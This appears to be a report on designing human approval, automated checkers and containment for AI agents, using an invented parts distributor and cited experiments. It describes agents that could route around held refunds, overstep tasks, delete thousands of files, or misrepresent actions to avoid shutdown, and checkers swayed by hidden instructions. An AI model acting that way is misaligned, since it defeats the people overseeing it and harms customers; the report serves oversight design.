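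For decisions that the distributor's register assigns to a person's approval, single approval should be the starting point, with approval of whole plans for long jobs and of batches for similar cases. A delay is better suited to decisions the agent makes alone, as a safety margin for actions that are hard to undo. Reserved decisions need a person to weigh the facts and decide, so a request to confirm the agent's choice isn't enough. An agent can also refuse to act. OpenAI's Operator, which works in a web browser, refuses some high-risk operations entirely, according to Bengio and colleagues.

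### What the approver must see

IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, with extra information such as the risk of the action. The approver needs to know the agent's proposed action, its consequences and whether anyone can undo it, as well as the sources behind the proposal and the alternatives. The example below is an invented request to the distributor's finance manager.

| | |
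|---|---|
| Action | Replace the bank account on file for a pump supplier with a new account ending in 4471 |
| Effect | The next two payments, of €40,000 each, will go to the new account |
| Can it be undone? | The record, yes. Money already sent, probably not |
| Sources | An email from an address the supplier hasn't used before, with a letter attached; no phone call yet |
| Alternatives | Keep the old account; hold both payments until a clerk has phoned the supplier; reject the change |

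The unfamiliar email address is the strongest sign of fraud here. A shorter request that read "Update supplier details as requested?" would have given the manager no reason to hesitate.

A plain-language explanation can also leave out an effect of a command. In IMDA's example, CodeBuddy explains that a command will save a compressed copy of a database, with today's date in the filename, and won't change the original. Any programmer can follow this, but it doesn't mention that a second backup on the same day would normally overwrite the first, because the filename contains only the date.

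The payment system should fill in the account number and amount on the approval request directly from the instruction it is about to send, because the agent's description could differ from that instruction. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind, where researchers anticipate attacks that use harmless-looking summaries. The agent may add its reasons, but links to the original documents are more reliable.

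### When nobody answers

The finance manager will sometimes miss an approval request. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable, or if an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. If the system instead went ahead after a set time, a missed request would only delay the action.

A refusal can also cause harm, so an unanswered request should go to a deputy before it lapses. Suppose a €12,000 payment is due on Friday, and the request reaches the finance manager at ten on Tuesday. If she hasn't answered by ten on Wednesday, it goes to the finance director. If he hasn't answered by noon on Thursday, the request lapses and a clerk warns the supplier that the money will be late. The agent must then submit a new request with up-to-date facts, so nobody approves a week-old proposal by mistake.

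A request should go to the deputy only if the finance manager does not reply. A refusal should be final, because otherwise the agent could ask one approver after another until somebody agrees.

The best default is usually the outcome that is easiest to undo, so doing nothing isn't always the safest choice. If the agent suspects that a criminal has taken over a supplier's email account, waiting for approval could let the next payment go through. The agent should be able to hold the payment without approval, because a clerk can lift the hold in a moment. A clerk should then review the case the same day.

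### Carrying on while one action waits

When an agent requests approval for an action, only the work that depends on that action has to stop. If the agent stopped all its work at every request, it would be idle for much of the day. It can keep paying other suppliers while the €12,000 payment waits. But if the request is to change a supplier's bank details, every payment to that supplier should wait too, since nobody knows yet which account is right. The owner should list these dependencies for each type of request.

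The agent also mustn't reach the same result by another route. If a €450 refund is waiting for a clerk, the agent might grant €400 within its own limit and send a €50 voucher. To prevent this, the hold should apply to the customer's whole claim.

Work held for approval can also pile up. If 50 requests are waiting, for example, the system could alert the owner and start no more tasks that will need approval.

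### How many approvals four clerks can handle

Suppose that 8% of the distributor's 1,200 daily actions need approval and that each approval takes six minutes. This is three times as long as the quick check in the earlier examples, because these are the harder cases. The figures are invented, and the calculation is

hours per day = actions × share that needs approval × minutes per approval ÷ 60.

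That makes 96 approvals a day, which take 9.6 hours, too much for one clerk. At 20%, there are 240 approvals, which take 24 hours, so three of the four clerks would do nothing else. Dayos, the software company in IMDA's framework, sends 30% of its IT requests to an engineer for approval. At that share, the distributor would need 36 hours a day, more than the 32 hours its four clerks work in total.

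It is better to work out how many approvals there is time for before setting the triggers. If the company can spare eight hours a day, it has time for 80 approvals at six minutes each, or just under 7% of the actions.

Delays can occur even when staff seem to have enough time in total to review every request. If 32 of the 96 requests are waiting when the office opens at nine, two clerks need 96 minutes to clear them, and the last customer gets an answer at 10:36. Some requests also need a particular person. If 30 of the 96 have to go to the finance manager, she spends three hours a day on them, however many clerks are free.

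Reviewing similar requests in batches can reduce the work. If 180 of the 240 requests take one minute each in a batch, and the other 60 still take six minutes, the total falls from 24 hours to nine. The company would have to measure whether a minute is enough for a real check. If there are still too many requests, it can drop the triggers that fail the earlier cost test, hire another clerk or give the agents less to do. Any of these is better than keeping all the triggers and hoping that the clerks speed up.

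### Relaxing approval as a record builds up

A company can require less approval once an agent has done well at a type of decision. Bengio and colleagues call this graduated autonomy, and write that greater freedom should be "earned rather than granted by default". Under this principle, the companies that develop agents should use performance data to decide when to relax approval, instead of fixing an agent's autonomy once.

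This report relies partly on the experience of companies that sell agents. Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and Perplexity warned that people stop scrutinising frequent prompts. These companies benefit if their products interrupt customers less, though their warning may still be right. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so they may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up supervision.

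Utah is testing a gradual reduction in physician review of AI prescriptions. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been able to prescribe topical acne treatments to adults there without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The AI can only choose from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or oral medicines.

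Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. A physician might disagree with as many as one prescription in 25. In the first stage, the physician can correct such a prescription before the patient sees it, but in the second, the patient may already have started the treatment. Correcting it late is probably acceptable for an acne cream, which the patient can stop using, but far less so for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

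ASCO AI in Oncology describes stages that depend on the number of patients. Even if the physicians found no mistakes among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be around 3%. A stronger design would also set a maximum number of errors for moving to the next stage.

Nolla can't loosen the rules by itself, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes its safety protocol. The twelve-month agreement is expressly not an endorsement by the state. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions of federal law, which Utah can't waive. For example, the AI might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

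An earlier Utah pilot with another company, Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals but moves more slowly. According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the programme was still in its first phase when its five-month results came out. The AI mostly agreed with the physicians, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since started an independent review. Renewals might need fewer checks because a doctor has already chosen the drug, although some of the drugs may be riskier than acne cream. The difference between the two pilots suggests that these thresholds depend more on judgement than on calculation.

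A company can also begin with a narrow set of users and systems. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first limited coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems and allowed no external tools. Meanwhile, the agency built central logging, tested the safeguards against attacks and found ways to make the approvers' work less demanding.

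The distributor could apply the same idea to refunds between €400 and €600. A clerk reviews the first 300 before the agent grants them. If she rejects or corrects no more than three, the agent grants the next 1,000 alone and a clerk reviews them the following morning. If the results are still good, a weekly sample of 50 is enough. Corrections have to count as errors, because otherwise the agent gets credit for the clerk's work. The customer service manager, as owner, decides on each move to a lighter level of review. A person should still approve every change to suppliers' bank details, however good the agent's record is, because handling 300 honest requests well is little evidence that the agent would catch a dishonest one.

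### When to tighten it again

Approval requirements should tighten faster than they relax. One serious error is enough reason to go back a stage while the owner investigates. A new model from the AI supplier, a substantial change in the instructions or a new tool is also enough, because the old record came from a somewhat different agent. A change in the cases matters too, because the agent's record with local plumbers may not predict how well it will perform if the distributor starts selling to private customers in another country.

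The company should also go back a stage if its reviews lapse. If nobody has checked the weekly sample for a month, nobody knows whether the agent is still working properly. The system can make this change automatically, and the owner can reverse it once the reviews are up to date.

Tightening the approval rules requires more people, often at short notice. If a new model raises the share of actions that need approval from 8% to 20%, the distributor needs 14.4 more hours of clerks' work a day. It can delay the new model until enough clerks are available, if the supplier allows it. Otherwise the agents have to handle fewer cases until the clerks can keep up.

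## Testing whether human approval catches errors

An approval step only helps if the approver notices errors. The cost test for the distributor's decisions assumed that approvers catch half of all errors, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026 the share ranged from about 5% to more than 80%. The share depends on the type of error, how many requests came before it and what people believe about the AI.

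### A dangerous command among routine requests

The lowest rates come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these requests with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human approval.

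The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

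Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same. This loss of attention after many approvals is known as *approval fatigue*.

Testers also added very little to the automated check. They stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so having a person review the commands it passed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

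Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were paid to finish sessions and weren't working on their own systems, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own customer database is at risk. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. False alarms seem to be rare, though. Anthropic reports in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 by its employees.

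Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, though a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

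Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). This advice makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

### Why programmers stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

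The participants volunteered and described their own behaviour, so their actual behaviour is probably worse. Nearly half said they read carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups did different things in different settings, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on asking approvers how attentive they are.

About three quarters of the practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and nearly two thirds said they look harder at unexpected requests. Time pressure makes them check less closely. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns what a user wants from past approvals, because someone who repeatedly clicked "allow" may only have been in a hurry.

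Under the earlier invented figures, the distributor's four clerks have 96 requests to review a day. At six minutes each, a clerk who handled them alone would reach her fiftieth at about two in the afternoon. Reviewing an invoice for six minutes may tire people differently from reviewing a command for a few seconds, so it is unclear whether her attention would fall as far as the testers' did. Dividing the requests among several clerks would still be sensible.

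### Unwanted actions that look helpful

People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, including attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

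Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions. They had some advantages over Anthropic's testers, including plain descriptions of each action and unwanted actions that came up often. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the unwanted actions, although they had fewer decisions to make.

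A third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions referred to them. People who had answered "never" to a similar example shortly before still approved 24 of the 56 unwanted actions referred to them. All three groups felt about equally in control.

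The simulation put nobody's money or data at risk. The third group included people who joined later without random assignment, although the initial random sample gave a similar result. Some of the seven actions were also barely objectionable, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed. But the results suggest that "ask me" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If the distributor never wants its refund agent to read employees' emails, it should forbid this instead of asking a clerk to review each attempt.

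### Typing errors, broken rules and unfair marks

Checking figures in documents is closer to the distributor's work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers in the United States each checked ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and included errors.

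Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to apply a rule to find, even though the rules appeared on every screen. A clerk at the distributor might likewise notice €84,000 in place of €8,400 but miss a refund that breaks the warranty terms.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but attitudes to AI did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The distributor's keenest supporter of the new agents may therefore not be the best person to approve payments, though this doesn't mean that only sceptics should do it.

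The researchers also required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). For bank details, the small gain in accuracy would not justify missing more errors, because a missed fraud costs far more than an unnecessary phone call. Rejecting a request should therefore take no more work than approving it.

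The workers weren't experts and earned about £2 for the task, and more than half of the figures that counted towards the results contained errors. Real approvers know their subject better, but they encounter errors much less often and may not expect them.

Experts can miss errors too, particularly when the AI is too strict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own mark. Half thought the 5 came from a colleague, and half thought it came from an AI.

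When the work deserved an 8 and the suggested mark of 5 was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' marks were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. This gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger when the 5 was labelled as an AI's, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. The researchers' analysis suggests that many teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, though this is based on opinions the teachers gave after marking.

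Each teacher marked one invented exercise with no consequences for a student. The task was also unusually clear, and people might rely more on the AI, or more on their own judgement, if the task were vaguer. Even so, the result suggests that the distributor should test refusals as well as payments. A clerk may check a generous refund closely but let a wrong refusal stand, leaving the customer to bear the loss.

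### When the AI changes the reviewer's choice

Sometimes the AI introduces an error that the person would not have made alone. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, presented in October 2025, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants picked three of five men to interview. Two of the five were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and including him helped hide the purpose of the study.

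The University of Washington reports that participants in a study there chose white and non-white applicants equally often without AI advice. When a simulated AI favoured either group, participants favoured the same group. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences.

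The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill, so experienced recruiters might have resisted the bias more. But closer reading alone could not have solved the problem, because the four candidates were equally qualified. Each choice was defensible, and the bias showed only across many choices. To detect it, a company needs to compare results for different groups over months, which an approver who sees one case at a time can't do.

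People can also make good AI output worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a Yale experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with access to one of 13 AI models. On tasks that involved analysis and writing, experts rated the work of people without AI 3.5 out of 7 on average. People with AI scored about 4.35, however capable their model was, while the best models scored above 6 when they worked alone.

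People therefore improved on the weakest models' work but made some of the best models' work worse. Participants did the work themselves with a chatbot and never had to judge a finished proposal, so the experiment didn't test approval, but it is still relevant to approval systems that let people edit an agent's proposals. If a clerk changes a correct refund from €450 to €400, the system will record the change as careful supervision even though the customer has lost €50.

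### Managers who supervise an "AI employee"

The name a company gives its agent may also affect how well people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 813 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to check the same five documents, which had built-in errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some that a human employee called Alex had written them.

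The label had no clear effect across all managers, but it did affect those whose companies already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, a practice reported by 23% of the 1,261 managers in an earlier survey. In the affected group, the score for finding errors without raising false alarms fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of 16%, when the author was labelled an "AI employee". The share who asked for a further review rose from 50% to about 72%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They also took less responsibility for the documents and assigned more to the AI. The human employee's name had no comparable effect on their accuracy.

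The paper is preliminary, and its main result comes from a subgroup. If 23% also applied to the 813 managers, that subgroup had fewer than 190 people, divided among three labels. Companies that put agents on their charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although the researchers found that neither size nor AI use explained the pattern. The distributor could call the software a payment agent and put only the finance director's name on the chart at no cost.

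### The bank-details check with worse approvers

In the cost test, checking a supplier's new bank details cost €15 and had an expected benefit of €80. With the same invented error rate and loss but the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, the benefit is

0.002 × 0.136 × €80,000 = €21.76

for the average tester, which is still above the cost. At the 5% that testers reached after 50 requests, it falls to €8, and the check no longer pays for itself. The break-even catch rate is 9.4%.

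These rates come from a coding test and only illustrate how much the share of errors caught depends on the approver. A clerk who phones the supplier on a known number learns something that isn't in the request, so she should catch far more errors than a tester who reads a line of text. But if she approves the change without calling, her rate may be closer to the lower figures.

The catch rate matters more for refunds. Under the earlier assumptions, having a clerk approve refunds was worthwhile above €400. If clerks caught only 13.6% of the errors, that limit would rise to about €1,470. Reviewing a €500 refund, for example, would cost €2 and save an average of 68 cents. The distributor would then have to improve the review, raise the limit or find another way to check the refunds.

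### Should an automated checker replace the approver?

A second AI system could do the approver's job instead. In Anthropic's experiment, such a checker caught far more errors than people did, and it didn't tire. Using it only to flag cases for a person may lose much of the benefit, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unwanted actions that a model had correctly passed to them. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on a résumé experiment with racially biased AI, argues that human-in-the-loop policies fall short because people can't adequately recognise the AI's bias in their own decisions.

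The few decisions that legally require meaningful human involvement can't be left to a second AI system. A careless approver doesn't meet that requirement either, so the legal argument supports better human review.

The person who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the one who approves it. Supporters of human approval are right that software can't answer for a mistake, but the distributor's finance director already answers for supplier payments that the agent makes alone. She could also answer for the choice of checker, as long as she knows how often it fails and has the authority to replace it.

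A more serious objection is that similar models may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic's checker is itself a Claude model. To make it more independent, the company withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's arguments and any instructions hidden in web pages from influencing the checker, but it also means the checker can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. A payment checker would have the same difficulty. It couldn't recognise a forged invoice without seeing it, but if it did see it, it might accept the forgery just as the agent had.

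The 89% also comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, the checker missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

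People still have an advantage on questions of consent and purpose. For example, the user knows what she meant by "clean up". People also have to set policy, such as how generous to be with expired warranties, before a checker can apply it.

The comparison also depends on how good the human review is. Anthropic writes that auto mode is a large improvement for users who had switched off all permission requests, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action.

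There is a strong case for using an automated checker on frequent actions with clear rules, provided it can block actions and not just flag them. The distributor could try one on refunds above €400 and compare its decisions with those of the clerks on the same cases. People should keep decisions where they can obtain facts the checker lacks, for example by phoning a supplier, or where the company has to decide what it wants.

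### Measuring your own approvers

None of these experiments studied approvers in a finance office, so the distributor has to test how well its own approvers catch errors. It can use four measures, each with a weakness that another can partly offset.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that approvers catch | Easy errors make the approvers look too good |
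| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the documents | A long time may only mean that the window stayed open |
| Rejection rate | Sudden changes, or differences between people with similar cases | A low rate is right if the agent is rarely wrong |
| Second review of a sample | Missed errors in real cases, and correct actions that approvers blocked | The second reviewer may miss the same errors |

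Planting errors is the most direct test. Airports have long tested security staff this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The distributor could mix two false requests a week into the normal ones, such as a refund for an item the customer never returned. The payment system must recognise these requests and block them even if somebody approves them, just as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test never ran.

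The planted errors should vary in difficulty. If the distributor planted only swapped digits, it might measure a catch rate of 80% and never learn that its clerks miss most requests that break a rule. Some errors should come late in the day, to show whether attention falls. They should also be rare, because an approver who expects an error in every fifth request will read more closely than usual.

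An approver could catch every planted error by refusing everything, so the company needs two rates:

catch rate = wrong proposals refused ÷ all wrong proposals

false-alarm rate = correct proposals refused ÷ all correct proposals.

Beck and colleagues used equivalent measures. They called a missed error an undercorrection and a false alarm an overcorrection.

A reliable catch rate takes months to measure. After 25 weeks, the distributor would have results for 50 planted errors. If its approvers caught 40 of them, the measured rate would be 80%, but the true rate could lie between about 67% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to show that approving new bank details is worthwhile, but too wide to rank four clerks against each other. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when, and the company should use the results to improve the process. Clerks who fear punishment for missing an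 error may start refusing requests to be safe.

The time people spend on a decision is a limited guide to whether they get it right. Beck's participants took an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Very short times can still show that someone skipped the check. If the finance manager approves a change of bank details four seconds after opening a request with two attachments, she hasn't read them.

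A rejection rate is informative only when compared with an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a second review suggests that 4% of requests contain an error, and a clerk rejects 0.5% of all requests. Even if every rejection is correct, she catches at most one error in eight.

The second review uses real cases. Over four weeks, the distributor's approvers handle 1,920 requests. Suppose they refuse 80, and a closer look shows that 64 refusals were right and 16 were false alarms. A second person then checks a random 184 of the 1,840 approved requests and finds four errors. All the approved requests together probably contain about 40 errors, so the approvers caught 64 of roughly 104, or 62%. At six minutes each, checking the 184 requests takes a little over 18 hours, or just under an hour per working day.

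The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first decision or the agent's recommendation, because either could influence her. She will still miss some errors, so the true catch rate is probably somewhat below 62%.

The distributor can use the results to decide what to change. If approvers do worse in the afternoon, it can spread the requests over more people. If they miss broken rules, it can show them the relevant rule next to the facts it applies to. Reminding approvers that the AI makes mistakes may also help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But an approver can notice an error and still approve the request, so the distributor should plant errors again after each change to see whether the catch rate has risen.

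## Stopping an AI system and limiting the damage

Some errors will get past every approver and checker, and the company then has to limit the harm. *Containment* means the steps that stop an incident from doing more damage, before anyone knows its cause. Finding the cause can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation by Brennen (2026) from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks. The plan has to work without a diagnosis, because the cause may never be clear. Microsoft warns that an investigation may never isolate a single defect, since bad behaviour can result from a mixture of training data, the user's situation and the documents a model retrieves.

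Official guidance covers only part of the problem. The current guide from NIST, the US standards institute, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which deals with cybersecurity incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. As of May 2026, NIST was still planning its recommendations on misuse and malfunction. Yet Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those cases predate today's agents, but a company that prepares only for attacks will probably be unprepared for a refund agent with a faulty rule.

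### The steps in order

The table lists the containment steps and who decides on each one at the distributor.

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Anyone, including customers and suppliers | Warnings go to people who don't read them |
| Declare an incident | The owner or her deputy | Everyone waits for proof |
| Pause the agent | Anyone with stop authority, or software | The agent continues with a task it has already begun |
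| Revoke its credentials | The owner; an IT technician does the work | A forgotten credential still works |
| Hold queued actions | The owner or an approver | The bank releases payments that the agent sent earlier |
| Isolate connected systems | The owner, with the technician's advice | Other work stops unnecessarily |
| Warn those affected | The owner | The warning comes too late or gives a wrong cause |
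| Restore normal work | The owner | The fault comes back |

Suppose an overnight update to the accounting software drops the zeros at the start of invoice numbers. The payment agent no longer recognises some paid invoices, so it pays them again. By 10:20 it has made 33 payments that morning, and 12 of them are duplicates averaging €600. A supplier phones to ask why it has received the same money twice. (This incident and its figures are invented.)

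The clerk who takes the call pauses the agent at once, then looks through the morning's payments and finds the other duplicates. NIST recommends declaring an incident when events meet criteria the organisation has already set, and suggests considering a single lead for each incident. The distributor's criteria might be any payment to an account that isn't on file, or three wrong payments with the same apparent cause. The duplicates meet the second criterion, so the finance director's deputy declares an incident and takes charge.

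The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, makes an "incident commander" accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while an engineer does the technical work. This arrangement makes sense for a decision that affects many teams, but a clerk should be able to call a pause without waiting for the commander.

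The pause has to work from outside the agent, so the clerk's stop button should make the surrounding software refuse any further action by the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Even an agent that reliably follows instructions could finish a long task before it processes a message to stop.

Revoking the credentials adds protection in case the pause fails. The technician cancels the payment agent's access to the bank and the ledger, then tests whether the old credentials still work, since some systems check permission only once. The technician also has to cancel any authority the payment agent passed to the agent that runs the bank connection.

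Another 18 payments are already at the bank, waiting for release at two o'clock. The finance manager puts them on hold. If she deleted them, the company would have to work out again which suppliers it still had to pay.

Other agents and employees use the same ledger, which now contains false entries. The technician marks the morning's payment entries as unreliable and stops other agents from using them. Disconnecting the whole ledger would be simpler, but the warehouse might need it to ship orders.

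Clerks then phone the suppliers that received duplicate payments and ask them to return or credit the money. The clerks shouldn't guess at the cause. Warnings are more urgent when the people affected can still protect themselves, for example if an agent has sent customers' bank details to a stranger.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and practical drills that measure response times. The distributor could pause the payment agent on a quiet morning and measure the time until the last payment leaves. It might find that the stop button works but that nobody on duty can hold payments at the bank.

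### Stopping only part of the system

The finance director doesn't always have to stop everything. The table compares four possible stops.

| What stops | Example | What continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of action | Refunds for late delivery | About 860 other refunds a day | The agent may grant the same refund for another reason |
| One credential | The payment agent's access to the bank | Matching invoices and preparing payments | Another credential may allow the same action |
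| One agent | The refund agent | Supplier payments and account changes | Other agents may have the same fault |
| All agents | Everything that runs on the rented model | Only work that people do by hand | Most of the 1,200 daily actions pile up |

Cutting off the agent's access to the bank might be enough to stop the duplicate payments. The agent could continue to prepare payments, and a clerk could check them against the bank statement. The Directorate recommends designing agents for "graceful degradation", so that they keep some functions when others fail. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technical standards for government bodies, likewise expects authorised staff to be able to adjust an agent's actions as well as pause or stop them.

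A narrow stop works only if the company knows where the fault is. If the finance director blocked payments only to the supplier that phoned, the agent would keep paying others twice. The Governance Institute of Australia, commenting on a proposed US law on AI kill switches, describes a kill switch as one tool among several and a last resort. That is reasonable when the company knows which part has failed, but otherwise it is safer to start with a wide stop and then release the parts that turn out to be sound. A full stop of one hour delays about 150 of the distributor's actions, and the agents can usually catch up the same day.

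A stop lasting several days is much more disruptive, because four clerks can't do work that once took twelve. The containment plan should therefore name someone to decide, after the first hour or two, which parts can resume.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can cause new errors. Suppose someone stops the payment agent after it has instructed the bank but before it has marked the invoice as paid. When it restarts, it finds the invoice still marked as unpaid and pays it again.

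A normal pause should let the agent finish or cancel its current transaction and then block any new ones. An immediate cut-off is better when even one more action could do serious harm, for instance when an attacker controls the agent or the agent is deleting files. The technician should then revoke the agent's credentials first, and someone has to check for half-finished transactions afterwards. Giving each payment a unique reference also helps prevent duplicate payments, provided the payment system rejects repeated references.

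Other work may depend on the agent too. If the warehouse waits for the account agent to confirm a customer's new address before sending anything, stopping that agent also delays deliveries. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires Australian government bodies to analyse the impact of retiring an AI system, including what depends on it and which alternatives could keep the service going. This requirement covers planned retirement. An emergency leaves hardly any time for such an analysis, so the distributor should list these dependencies in its containment plan beforehand.

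Some AI systems can't be safely switched off. A payment agent can leave the money where it is, but stopping an agent that controls the cooling in a medicine store could spoil the medicines. The plan for stopping that agent needs a safe fallback, such as a fixed temperature maintained by an ordinary thermostat.

### Stops that can't wait for a person

In September 2026, a programmer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, so TechRadar's report of it, *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, is unconfirmed. But the speed is plausible for a computer. At about 468 files a second, someone who took 15 seconds to notice and react would have lost about 7,000 files.

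A rough formula shows why reaction time matters:

damage before the stop = actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect × loss per action.

In the earlier example, an agent sends 5,000 wrong payments of €1,000 each in an hour. About €833,000 leaves the account if a clerk needs ten minutes to notice and stop it, but only about €7,000 if software stops it after five seconds, which is faster than any clerk could be trained to react.

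Two kinds of automatic control can limit the damage. A *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given period and delays the rest. With a limit of 20 deletions a minute, the coding agent could have deleted only about 35 files in 103 seconds. An *automatic cut-off* pauses the agent or removes its access once it crosses a threshold. The Directorate recommends both, including triggers that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

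The distributor should limit the number of records changed and the euros paid, rather than the number of commands, because one command can delete a folder containing 48,000 files. A rate limit doesn't help where a single action can do all the damage, as at PocketOS, so the company needs to require prior approval or a delay for such actions.

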